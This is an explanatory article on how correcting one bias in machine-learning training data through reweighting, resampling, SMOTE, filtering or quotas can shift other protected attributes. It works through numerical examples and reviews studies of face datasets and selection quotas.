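# How correcting one bias in training data can create another

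## What rebalancing training data means and what counts as a new skew

OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. Models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew fewer women and more men than models trained on the full set.

The filter was designed to screen content, but it also changed the gender balance. Efforts to make data fairer can have similar side effects. Developers of machine-learning systems often find that their data favor one group, and they try to fix this by rebalancing, which means adding examples, removing some, or giving some more weight. Personal characteristics tend to be correlated with one another and with the outcomes in the data, so a correction for race can also shift the balance on gender or age. It can also overcorrect and reverse the original bias.

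### Attributes, shares and subgroups

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which unequal treatment is a concern. Which attributes count as protected depends on the application, according to *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which describes IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. The targeted attribute is the one a correction is meant to address, and any other protected attribute is untargeted.

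A tiny data set helps with the rest of the vocabulary. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, work with an example of ten job applicants, whose records include sex, ethnicity and whether they got the job:

| | Native | Non-native | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 3 (3 got the job) | 2 (1 got the job) | 5 (4 got the job) |
| Women | 3 (2 got the job) | 2 (0 got the job) | 5 (2 got the job) |
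| All | 6 (5 got the job) | 4 (1 got the job) | 10 (6 got the job) |

A marginal share is the proportion of the data with a given value of one attribute, regardless of other attributes. The edges of the table show these shares, which are 50% for women and 60% for natives. The four inner cells show the joint distribution, or how often each combination occurs. The people in one cell form a subgroup.

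The marginal shares do not determine how many applicants fall into each combination of gender and native status. Five native men, no non-native men, one native woman and four non-native women would produce the same marginal shares. A developer who checks only that half the applicants are women and 60% are native cannot tell the two data sets apart.

### Three kinds of skew

"Skew" can mean an imbalance in representation, in association with a label, or in error rates. A data set or model can have one of these without the others, so it matters which one a claim is about.

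Representation skew is about how many. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, a study of data balancing at Google DeepMind, define it as the largest gap, over all groups k, between a group's share of the data and a target share π:

max over k of |πₖ − shareₖ|

If the target is half men and half women, a data set with men in 80% of the images has a representation skew of 0.3. Real skews are usually smaller. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Of the roughly 200 million people labelled, about 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

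Association skew is a link between a group and a label. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure it as the largest difference in how often a label occurs inside and outside a group. The ten applicants have no representation skew on sex, but 80% of the men got the job, compared with 40% of the women. In LAION-400M, men's share of the images with crime-related captions was 57% higher than their baseline share. For people who appeared Middle Eastern, it was 206% higher, or about triple, and for white people it was 22% lower. Adding pictures of women until there are as many women as men would not, by itself, remove any of these associations.

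Models do learn these associations. Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and with the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a linear fit, how often a concept appeared alongside men or women explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias across concepts. That is a good reason to work on the data, but because the other 30–40% is unexplained, we shouldn't expect a model's bias to match changes in the data exactly.

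Error-rate skew appears only when a system makes predictions and gets more of them wrong for some groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the face-search software in the UK's Police National Database. The testers searched for people who were not in the reference database and counted how often the software still returned a match. At a match threshold of 0.8, it did so in 0.04% of searches for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The reference database held about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups, so unequal numbers in that database cannot explain the gap. The composition of the software's training data is a separate question. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the rate of correct matches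 was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

### Two ways to put a number on a gap

The IBM toolkit alone includes more than 70 bias metrics. Two of them are enough to follow most of the research on rebalancing.

Write A = 1 for the privileged group, the one that has tended to get the good outcome, and A = 0 for the unprivileged group. Y is the true label and Ŷ the model's prediction, with 1 as the favorable value. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, give the statistical parity difference as the gap in favorable predictions:

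SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If a lender's model approves 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, SPD is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, or 20 percentage points against women. The same formula can be applied to training data by replacing the prediction Ŷ with the label Y. For the ten applicants, this gives 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.40.

The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true outcome is favorable:

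EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose 40 of those women and 60 of those men would repay, and the model approves exactly these people. EOD is then 40/40 − 60/60 = 0, but SPD is still −0.20.

This example is roughly the argument for the second metric. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the criterion behind it partly because requiring equal approval rates rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the true proportion who have the outcome. They also objected that equal approval rates allow careless selection. A lender could approve the same proportion of men and women, choosing the men for their creditworthiness and the women arbitrarily, and still have an SPD of zero. This could happen without ill intent if the lender has little data on women.

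EOD has its own weakness because it assumes Y is correct. That may be fine for loan repayment. In hiring, though, Y often records whom an employer chose in the past. If those choices favored men, a model can match them perfectly, get an EOD of zero and still favor men.

Both metrics extend to subgroups. Chen and colleagues take the difference between the best-off and worst-off subgroups, so favorable rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% give an SPD of 30 points. For the ten applicants, the SPD is 100 points, since every native man got the job and no non-native woman did. That figure means little because the data include only two non-native women, and one different decision would have moved their rate from 0 to 50%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small subgroups regularly raise false alarms for this reason, and proposes statistical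 tests that adapt to the size of the group.

### Where a correction can act

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the data before training, the training procedure, or the model's outputs afterwards. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counts 123 that change the data, 212 that change the training procedure and 56 that change the outputs. Some publications are in more than one group.

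Ferrara describes the usual trade-offs of each approach. Corrected data can be used to train any kind of model, but the correction may remove useful and legitimate patterns, and there are few theoretical guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost. Adding a fairness penalty during training typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness, but it works only with certain model designs. Adjusting the outputs suits systems already in use because it requires no retraining, but it can make the predictions worse.

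Rebalancing happens in the data. Reweighting keeps every example and changes how much each one counts. Kamiran and Calders give every combination of a group s and a label c the weight

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

The top of the fraction is the share of the data that the combination would have if group and label were independent, and the bottom is the share it actually has. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got the job, so under independence 30% of the data would be successful women. The actual share is 20%, so their weight is 1.5. Unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75, and the one unsuccessful man 2. In the weighted data, women and men both have a success rate of 60%, the original overall rate. During training, a mistake on an example with weight 2 counts twice as much as a mistake on an example with weight 1.

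Resampling reaches similar proportions by duplicating, generating or dropping examples. In a larger example from the same paper, a disadvantaged group has 8 successes and 12 failures, and a favored group has 12 successes and 8 failures. Resampling brings all four counts to 10. The developer can copy or drop examples at random, or choose borderline ones, where discrimination is most likely to have decided the outcome. SMOTE, a popular alternative to copying, generates synthetic examples close to existing ones.

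Filtering removes examples based on their content, without considering group proportions, so it can skew those proportions. In an example from OpenAI, a data set is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Two thirds of the remaining pictures are then of cats. Giving each remaining dog picture a weight of 2 restores the even split, so reweighting can repair a skew caused by filtering if someone notices it.

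(Deleting the sex column from the data is something else again, and Kamiran and Calders found that it does not always remove the discrimination, because other columns can stand in for sex.)

### Spillover, subgroup harm and overshoot

The weights for the ten applicants close the sex gap completely but widen the gap on ethnicity, the untargeted attribute. Before weighting, 5 of 6 natives and 1 of 4 non-natives got the job, a gap of 58 points. In the weighted data, the rates are 89% and 18%, a gap of 70 points. This is spillover, a change on an untargeted attribute caused by correcting the targeted one.

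Sex and ethnicity are unrelated in the table, where three in five men and three in five women are native, but they are connected through the hiring outcome. The largest weight goes to the only unsuccessful man, who is non-native, and the weight of 1.5 goes to the two successful women, who are both native.

Harm to a subgroup is a separate issue, because a group's average can improve while some of its members gain nothing or do worse. In the weighted data, women's success rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the rate for non-native women stays at zero and the rate for non-native men drops from 50% to 27%.

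Overshoot reverses the original bias in the targeted attribute. If the developer had given successful women a weight of 3 instead of 1.5, women's rate would have been 75% against 60% for men, and the data would have favored women.

These outcomes call for different checks, though people often lump them together as "the fix backfired". A before-and-after comparison on sex alone would reveal the overshoot but none of the other outcomes. Checking sex and ethnicity separately would also reveal the spillover, but could still miss what happened to non-native men.

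### Skewed compared with what?

Before anyone can call one of the distributions these numbers describe unfair, someone has to decide what it should have been, and reasonable people disagree about that. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore leave the target π open in their definition.

One common target is population shares. Girrbach and colleagues note that earlier studies compared image generators with US labor statistics, which makes sense if pictures of an occupation should resemble the people who do it. But a model that matches the statistics also reproduces whatever inequality they contain. Another target is equal shares, which *CLIP the Bias* defends for pictures that contain no evidence about gender, where a model has no grounds for leaning either way. A third target is the makeup of the unfiltered data. OpenAI used it for DALL·E 2, aiming only to stop the model trained on filtered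 data from being more biased than one trained on unfiltered data. This target is the least ambitious of the three and probably the easiest to check, but it leaves the bias of the original data in place.

The choice of target can decide whether a correction counts as a success. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 20% of its pictures in the raw data and 15% after filtering. A correction that brings them to 30% of the pictures meets the population target, but it is 20 points short of equal shares and 10 points above the raw data.

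The target is sometimes set by law. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite clear historical evidence that male drivers have more accidents. An insurer's model could match the base rates accurately and still not meet the legal requirement.

Even a carefully stated target can leave combinations of groups unspecified. The target π in *CLIP the Bias* lists groups one at a time, for instance perceived women, perceived men, and each of ten skin tones. A data set could match every entry on that list and still contain hardly any dark-skinned women, because the list sets each group's overall share but not the share of each combination of perceived gender and skin tone.

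## How weighting one attribute changes the others

When a developer gives more weight to people with one attribute, their other attributes get more weight too. If the dark-skinned people in a photo collection are mostly men, giving them more weight also gives more weight to men. A developer can work out the size of this side effect with a short calculation before training anything.

### The marginal-shift rule

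P(a) is the share of the data in which the targeted attribute A has the value a, and q(a) is the share the developer wants. Every example in group a gets the weight q(a)/P(a). If b is a value of an untargeted attribute, such as "woman", then P(b | a) is the proportion of group a that has it.

Before weighting, people who belong to group a and also have b make up P(a) × P(b | a) of the data. Multiplying this by the weight cancels P(a) and leaves q(a) × P(b | a). Adding up the groups gives the new marginal share:

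new share of b = Σₐ q(a) × P(b | a)

The proportions P(b | a) stay as they were, because everyone in a group gets the same weight. Only the mix of groups changes.

If A has just two values, 1 and 0, one group gains exactly what the other loses. Subtracting the old share of b from the new one then gives

shift in b = [q(1) − P(1)] × [P(b | 1) − P(b | 0)]

This is the size of the correction multiplied by the difference between the groups. As long as the developer changes the shares at all, the shift is zero only if b is equally common in both groups. It can never be larger than the correction itself. (With three or more groups there is another way to get zero, because a rise from one group can cancel a fall from another.)

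Suppose 20% of the photographs in a collection of 1,000 show dark-skinned people, and the developer wants that share to be 50%. Each photograph of a dark-skinned person gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each photograph of a light-skinned person gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The table gives the counts before and after weighting.

| | Women | Men | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-skinned | 400 → 250 | 400 → 250 | 800 → 500 |
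| Dark-skinned | 50 → 125 | 150 → 375 | 200 → 500 |
| All | 450 → 375 | 550 → 625 | 1,000 → 1,000 |

The skin tone groups are now equal in size, but the share of women has dropped from 45% to 37.5%. The rule gives the same answer. The share of dark-skinned people rose by 0.3, and women are 25% of that group and 50% of the light-skinned group, so the share of women changes by 0.3 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.075.

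The decline in women's overall share is entirely among light-skinned women, who went from 40% of the data to 25%. Dark-skinned women went from 5% to 12.5%. A developer might reasonably accept this change, but the gender skew has grown from 5 percentage points to 12.5, measured against a target of equal shares.

The calculation requires the joint distribution of skin tone and gender. If the developer knew only that the collection was 20% dark-skinned and 45% women, anywhere from none to all of the dark-skinned people could be women. After balancing skin tone, women would make up 28% of the data if none of the dark-skinned people were women and 66% if all of them were.

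Balancing gender with a second round of weights partly undoes the first round. Raising the share of women from 37.5% back to 50% lowers the share of dark-skinned people from 50% to 46.7%, because the women in this collection are more often light-skinned than the men. Weights chosen for a second attribute can undermine those chosen for the first, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason for correcting several attributes together.

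### Breaking the link between race and a label

The weights so far change how much each group counts, but not the rate of good outcomes within each group. Removing an association skew requires the formula that Kamiran and Calders applied to the ten job applicants, which gives each combination of group and label its own weight.

Weighting one attribute can affect another that is not in the formula. A larger example has 1,000 people of two races, and a positive label might mean that an employer hired the person.

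| | People | Positive labels | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race 1, women | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Race 1, men | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Race 0, women | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Race 0, men | 400 | 180 | 45% |

Race 1 has 320 positive labels among 500 people, or 64%. Race 0 has 200 among 500, or 40%, so the race gap is 24 percentage points. Women and men each have 260 among 500, or 52%. A developer who checked the two attributes separately would find a gap by race but none by sex.

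The developer therefore reweights on race. Half the people belong to race 1 and 52% of all labels are positive. If race and label were independent, people of race 1 with positive labels would make up 0.5 × 0.52 = 26% of the data. They actually make up 32%, so their weight is 0.26/0.32 = 0.8125. The same calculation gives weights of 1.33 for race 1 with a negative label, 1.3 for race 0 with a positive label and 0.8 for race 0 with a negative label.

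Both races now have a rate of 52%. For the sexes, the weighted counts have to be added up across races:

- Women's positive labels come to 240 × 0.8125 + 20 × 1.3 = 221, and their negative labels to 160 × 1.33 + 80 × 0.8 = 277. Their rate is 44%.
- Men's positive labels come to 80 × 0.8125 + 180 × 1.3 = 299, and their negative labels to 20 × 1.33 + 220 × 0.8 = 203. Their rate is 60%.

Closing a 24-point race gap has opened a sex gap of about 15 points.

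The marginal-shift rule applies separately to the positive and negative examples. Among the positives, the weights cut race 1's share from 62% to 50%. Women are 75% of race 1's positives and only 10% of race 0's, so their share of all positives falls from 50% to 42.5%. Among the negatives, race 1's share goes up, and women's share rises from 50% to 58%. The two changes nearly cancel, leaving women at about 50% overall, so a check on representation would miss the problem.

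A developer can easily apply the method without noticing any of this. The documentation for AIF360, the IBM toolkit, describes a ready-made version in which the developer only has to name the privileged and unprivileged groups. If the developer names only races, the toolkit calculates the weights without regard to sex.

### Did the weights create the sex gap?

Men did better than women of the same race from the start, by 20 points in race 1 and 25 points in race 0. This gap didn't show in the overall rates because 80% of the women belonged to race 1, where both sexes did better than in race 0. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that appears within every group can shrink, disappear or reverse in the pooled data.

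There is a good case that the weights only exposed an existing bias. In race 1, the odds of a positive label (the number of positive labels for each negative one) are 80 to 20 for men and 240 to 160 for women, so men's odds are 2.67 times as high. The weights multiply both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2.67. In race 0, the ratio is 3.27 before and after weighting.

The weighted data still understate the difference between women and men. If half of each sex had belonged to each race, the original rates would have been 40% for women and 62.5% for men, a gap of 22.5 points. The weighted data show a gap of only about 15 points, because most women still belong to race 1.

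But a model trained on the original data with a sex column and no race column would have no basis for treating men and women differently. If it were trained on the weighted data instead, it would learn to favor men, which would put the women it assesses at a new disadvantage.

The word "exposed" is also accurate only if people of the same race are the right people to compare. That seems reasonable here, since a person's sex does not affect their race. It would be less reasonable if the groups were types of job instead of races. An employer could discriminate by steering women into the worse-paid type, and a comparison within each type would miss this if the employer treated both sexes equally there.

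It seems fairest to say that the weights created the overall gap between women and men, but the disadvantage behind it was already there. The gap counts as spillover either way. The developer shouldn't treat the original 52% for both sexes as evidence that the data were fair on sex. Nor should they try to fix the new gap by returning to the unweighted data, which would restore the race gap.

Reweighting does not always reveal a hidden difference. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) gives an example with four people, in which an old man and a young woman get the good outcome and an old woman and a young man do not. The rate of good outcomes is 50% for each sex and each age group, but the gap between subgroups defined by both is 100 percentage points. Men do better than women among the old and worse among the young,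 so the differences cancel. Reweighting on age would give all four people a weight of 1 and change nothing.

Nor does spillover require a hidden difference. The ten job applicants already had a visible ethnic gap before the weights for sex widened it.

### Copying, relabelling and generating examples

Kamiran and Calders offer resampling for learning algorithms that cannot use weights, and it produces the same shift. In the photograph example, using four copies of each picture of a dark-skinned person gives 800 pictures of people of each skin tone, and 600 of the 1,600 pictures are of women. Dropping 600 pictures of light-skinned people at random leaves 400 pictures, about 150 of them of women. Women's share is 37.5% in both cases, though it will vary a little from run to run when pictures are dropped at random.

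Changing the labels can be worse. In a method that Kamiran and Calders call massaging, a model scores each applicant's chance of being labeled "hired". The developer then switches the highest-scoring rejected women to "hired" and an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected". With the ten applicants, switching one woman and one man closes the sex gap, but the woman is native and the man is non-native. Afterwards all six natives are hired and none of the four non-natives are, so the ethnic gap grows from 58 points to 100. Ten people are too few to generalize from, but the same thing can happen in larger datasets, because if scores are correlated with ethnicity, choosing people by score also chooses them by ethnicity.

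SMOTE adds synthetic examples to balance the labels, without considering any protected attribute. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) examined this effect on Adult, a widely used extract from the 1994 US census for predicting who earns more than $50,000. High earners make up 24% of the data. Women are 14% of the high earners and 40% of the low earners. Raising high earners to 50% of the data therefore lowers women's share from 34% to 27%, a change of 0.26 × (0.14 − 0.40), or about −7 points.

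The gap in income labels between women and men also grows. The same percentages imply that 10% of women and 31% of men are high earners in the original data, compared with 26% and 59% in the balanced data, a gap of 21 points in the first and 33 in the second. Chakraborty and colleagues found almost the same increase in the predictions of a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, whose statistical parity difference on sex rose from 0.21 to 0.33. They attribute the increase to the worsened sex balance. That may be part of the cause, but a gap in percentage points also tends to widen when the overall rate moves from 24% towards 50%, even if the odds ratio between the sexes stays the same.

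Their alternative, Fair-SMOTE, balances the label and a protected attribute together:

1. It splits the training data by label and protected attribute, which gives four subgroups if each has two values.
2. It finds the largest subgroup and generates new examples in the other three until all four are the same size.
3. For each new example, it picks a random "parent" from the subgroup and the parent's two nearest neighbors there. Categories such as occupation come from one of these three people. For numbers such as age, it usually moves the parent's value in proportion to the difference between the neighbors.
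4. It then trains a logistic regression, flips the protected attribute in every row, and deletes the rows for which the prediction changes. In the ten data sets of the study, between 3% and 19% of rows failed this test.

The third step is meant to preserve the relationships between columns, which is usually desirable, but it also preserves the relationship between the targeted attribute and every other protected attribute. In the 1,000-person example, balancing race and label with Fair-SMOTE adds 280 people, bringing each of the four subgroups up to 320. New people get their sex from the parent or a neighbor, so each subgroup should keep roughly its existing mix of women and men. Before any deletions in the fourth step, the rate is about 42% for women and 58% for men, the same 15-point gap that the weights produced. Chakraborty and colleagues also balanced sex and race together on Adult,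 using eight subgroups, and reduced the measured bias on both.

The rule still works when some of the pictures come from an image generator, but for those pictures P(b | a) has to describe the generator's output, because its mix of people may differ from the mix in the real data. Suppose the developer of the photograph collection adds 600 generated pictures of dark-skinned people. If 25% of them show women, as in the real pictures of dark-skinned people, women end up at 37.5% of the collection. If only 10% show women, the figure is 32%. Even an even split would leave women at 47%, because the real pictures show fewer women than men.

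There is some evidence that image generators have skews of this kind. *Fairness is in the details*, a 2025 audit of face data sets, examined faces from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, and classified them on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest skin, to type VI, the darkest. Women were 1.37 times as likely as men to be type I, and 66% of women were type II, compared with 52% of men. A larger proportion of the men than of the women must therefore have been types III to VI. A developer who selected only these darker faces to balance a collection would get a smaller proportion of women than the generator produces overall. The audit found no such link between gender and age. These results come from one generator, so they show that the problem can occur but give little indication of how common it is.

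### What happens in real face collections

Developers of face recognition have put a lot of work into balancing race, so face collections are a natural place to look for these shifts. Serna, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *SensitiveLoss*, used automatic classifiers to estimate the ethnicity and gender of the people in 13 popular collections. The marginal-shift rule then gives the share of women that each would have if its three ethnic groups counted equally. Here are six of them:

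| Collection | Women among Caucasians | Women among Africans and Indians | Women among Asians | Women overall | Women overall after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFW | 24% | 26% | 23% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| MegaFace | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| PubFig | 42% | 46% | 33% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 27% | 24% | 37% | 27.7% | 29.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 40% | 38% | 51% | 40.1% | 42.9% |
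| VGGFace | 47% | 54% | 58% | 48.4% | 53.1% |

The corrections are large, since Caucasians make up 70% to 85% of each of these collections and would drop to a third. The effects on gender are mostly small. In MegaFace, women are 43% of every ethnic group, so balancing ethnicity doesn't change their overall share. VGGFace has the biggest shift of all 13, at just under 5 percentage points, turning a small shortage of women into a small surplus. Most of the shifts in the table raise women's share, unlike the shift in the photograph example. Some of the numbers are uncertain. For example, PubFig covers only 200 people and is 3% Asian, so its figure for Asian women depends on a handful of individuals.

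These calculations show what balancing would do, but the evidence from collections already balanced by race is more mixed. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (RFW) has about 3,000 people from each of four groups: Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. In the paper of the same name, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) measured gender with a commercial face-analysis tool and reported similar distributions in all four groups. Serna and colleagues, however, state that women are less than 10% of the African group and about 35% of each of the other three. If they are right, women make up less than 29% of the whole collection, and every increase in the African group's share lowers that figure. The two claims can't both be true, so RFW is not a safe example until someone recounts the women and men in it. BUPT-Balancedface, a larger collection with 7,000 people from each of the same four groups, has no gender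 data, so nobody can work out its gender balance from the published figures.

The FairFace dataset is better documented. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it from Flickr photographs to balance seven racial groups. They labelled an initial random sample of 7,125 faces, estimated the racial makeup of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped sampling from the US and Europe. This amounts to reweighting by country, so it could shift anything that differs between countries, including who gets photographed.

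FairFace's training set has a gender skew in one racial group. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, list 2,847 women among its 9,216 Middle Eastern faces, or 31%. In the other six groups, women are between 47% and 50%. The effect on the whole training set is slight. Women are 47.0% of the images, and would be 48.9% without the Middle Eastern faces. The racial groups are only roughly equal in size, each making up 11% to 19% of the images, and making them exactly equal would lower the share of women to 46.4%. FairFace is therefore a race-balanced collection with a gender-skewed subgroup, but balancing by race did little damage to its overall gender balance.

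Such a skew does not always produce a matching skew in a model's errors. Krishnan and colleagues trained several gender classifiers on FairFace, which they treated as balanced by race and gender. The classifiers were least accurate for Black women, at about 75% on average, even though half of the Black faces were women. Among women, they were second most accurate for Middle Eastern women, even though the dataset had few of them.

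FairFace's balance on race did not make it balanced on skin tone either. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to sort faces from several collections into the ten tones of the Monk scale. FairFace had a reasonable share of tones 3 to 5, but neither it nor any of the other collections had a significant share of the five darkest. Kärkkäinen and Joo had sensible reasons for choosing race over skin color, including that lighting affects skin color in photographs and that skin color cannot separate groups such as East Asian and white people. Still, a developer who needs even coverage of skin tones can't assume that a race-balanced collection provides it.

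In FairFace's training set, age is far more uneven than race or gender. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted 25,598 people in their twenties and 842 over 70. These counts cannot show whether balancing the set by race contributed to the gap, because they describe only the finished collection, and Flickr may have few pictures of old people. FairFace's seven races, nine age groups and two genders make 126 combinations, so an even split would put about 690 images in each. The actual counts range from 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 to 2,972 of white women in their twenties.

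## Subgroups that lose when single attributes are balanced

Correcting for one attribute can hurt the subgroup that was doing worst, even when the totals for each group look balanced afterwards.

### A quota that hurts the worst-off group

Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) modelled a selection process, such as hiring or university admission, in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*. A quota gives each group a share of the places equal to its share of the candidates. They call it a "debiasing paradox" when a quota removes the bias between two groups but takes places from a subgroup that already had too few.

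The candidates in the model are green or orange, and each one is also a star or a circle. The selectors keep track of color and ignore shape. Every candidate has a true quality q, which follows the same bell curve in all four subgroups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The selectors see only a perceived quality:

perceived quality = q − d_color (if green) − d_shape (if a star)

A positive d is a penalty and a negative d is a bonus. Half the candidates are green and half are stars, but the two attributes are correlated. The parameter f, between 0 and 0.5, is the proportion of greens who are circles and also the proportion of oranges who are stars. When f is small, most greens are stars.

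In the worked example, f is 0.2, d_color is −0.5 and d_shape is 1.5. Greens get a bonus of half a standard deviation, and stars get a penalty three times as large. If the selectors take the top 20% of candidates, the model gives these results:

| Subgroup | Share of candidates | Average perceived quality | Selected without a quota | Selected with a color quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green circles | 10% | +0.5 | 49.6% | 59.1% |
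| Orange circles | 40% | 0 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Green stars | 40% | −1.0 | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Orange stars | 10% | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

Unbiased selectors would take 20% of every subgroup. These selectors favor greens over oranges of the same shape, but without a quota greens get only 38% of the places, because 80% of them are stars, whom the selectors disfavor. Greens therefore look like the victims of bias, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. The quota lowers the bar for all greens, including the green circles who were already furthest ahead, and raises it for all oranges, including the orange stars who were furthest behind.

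The quota also does some good. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 15 more green stars get a place, and they were badly underrepresented. Nearly all of those places come from orange circles, who had more than their share. Orange stars lose about one of their two places.

The paradox depends on oranges looking better than greens on average. The two averages are

oranges: −f × d_shape

greens: −(1 − f) × d_shape − d_color

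With the numbers above, these are −0.3 and −0.7. When greens get a bonus, the first average is higher than the second if

d_shape > −d_color / (1 − 2f)

For the example, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the penalty of 1.5 is well above it. If the penalty were below 0.83, greens would look better than oranges, and a quota would help orange stars. A weaker correlation between color and shape makes the paradox harder to produce. With f at 0.4 the penalty has to exceed 2.5, and with f at 0.5, where the attributes are unrelated, no penalty is large enough. (The condition is approximate, because it compares averages and a quota acts on the top of the ranking. With a penalty of 0.83, the two colors split a top-20% selection almost evenly, but greens still take about 55% of the top 1%.)

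Reweighting training data has a similar effect. Suppose a company trained a model on the selections made without a quota and used Kamiran and Calders' weights to equalize the two colors' success rates. In the weighted data, the success rate of orange stars would drop from 2.2% to 1.7%, and that of green circles would rise from about 50% to 58%.

Smirnov and colleagues also asked whether a quota leads to better choices. In the example, it slightly raises the average true quality of the people selected, from 1.18 to 1.20, compared with 1.40 for unbiased selectors. But a quota can also lower the average. For instance, when the selectors have no color bias but a large shape bias (a penalty of 3), the average drops from 0.97 to 0.88, because the quota lets in green circles of below-average quality while most of the good stars are still rejected. Something like this could happen if an employer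 penalized behavior that is more common among women, without penalizing women as such, and then adopted a gender quota.

This whole analysis assumes that true quality is equal across subgroups, which makes 20% the fair rate for each. If unequal schooling had left some groups less prepared, part of the gap in perceived quality would be real, and it would be much less clear which subgroups had too few places. The model also leaves out long-term effects, such as quotas changing who applies.

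### The paradox in real data

The 2020 preprint includes simulated quotas on four real data sets. In three of them, an underrepresented subgroup lost ground, but it was not the most underrepresented one:

- For 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago, a quota for women in the best-paid positions would further reduce the share of part-time men. Gender and full-time work are strongly correlated in these data, at 0.62.
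- For 80,210 scientists ranked by citations, a gender quota would reduce the share of men outside the US, who were already underrepresented, and leave US women overrepresented.
- COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In records from Broward County, Florida, men who were not African American were already underrepresented among the highest scores, and the correction made them rarer still. That is good for them, since a high score makes release before trial less likely.

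For COMPAS, the preprint lists race as the attribute to correct but then describes a correction for gender. Only a gender correction fits the result, because African Americans had higher scores and a race correction would have moved more men of other races into the top group.

The fourth data set covers 2,751 Russian students, ranked by their reading scores in the international PISA tests. The quota was for students from outside large cities and ignored socioeconomic status. Smirnov and colleagues report that students of lower socioeconomic status from smaller places, who were already the most underrepresented, became even more so.

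The reported result is hard to reconcile with the quota the preprint describes. A quota that gives more places to students from smaller communities lowers the cutoff for all of them, so none of their subgroups should lose. The result would require these students to have started with more than their share of the top places, but the preprint describes living in a large city as an advantage.

The peer-reviewed version, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2021), leaves out all four data sets. It distinguishes a weak form of the paradox, in which some underrepresented subgroup loses representation, from a strong form, in which the most underrepresented subgroup does. For the weak form, it cites research on elections, where quotas for minorities brought in more minority women but could reduce the number of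 majority women, who were already underrepresented. Its case for the strong form is theoretical. The strong form probably can happen in real selections, but the school data are not good evidence that it has.

Adding a second quota, for shape, would help with the bias against stars, but two separate quotas set only the totals for each color and each shape, not the number of orange stars. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, studied selectors who undervalue several overlapping groups, such as women and Black people, and who must choose a minimum number from each. They proved that under fairly general conditions no set of separate minimums recovers all the quality of an unbiased selection. In some cases the most they can achieve is 8/9 of that quality. Minimums for each subgroup, roughly in proportion to its size, can recover almost all of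 it. These results also assume that true quality has the same distribution in every group.

### Fair by sex, fair by race

Separate checks can miss even the most extreme differences between subgroups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each subgroup, the acceptances look like this:

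| | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The differences cancel, as they did in Duong and Conrad's example with four people, so the statistical parity difference is zero for both attributes. If the true outcomes were random and unrelated to race or sex, the equal opportunity difference would also be zero.

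The term "fairness gerrymandering" compares this to drawing electoral districts so that the totals come out a certain way. It can happen unintentionally, because training a model to be accurate while keeping the gaps for sex and race at zero does not penalize solutions that are unfair to subgroups defined by both.

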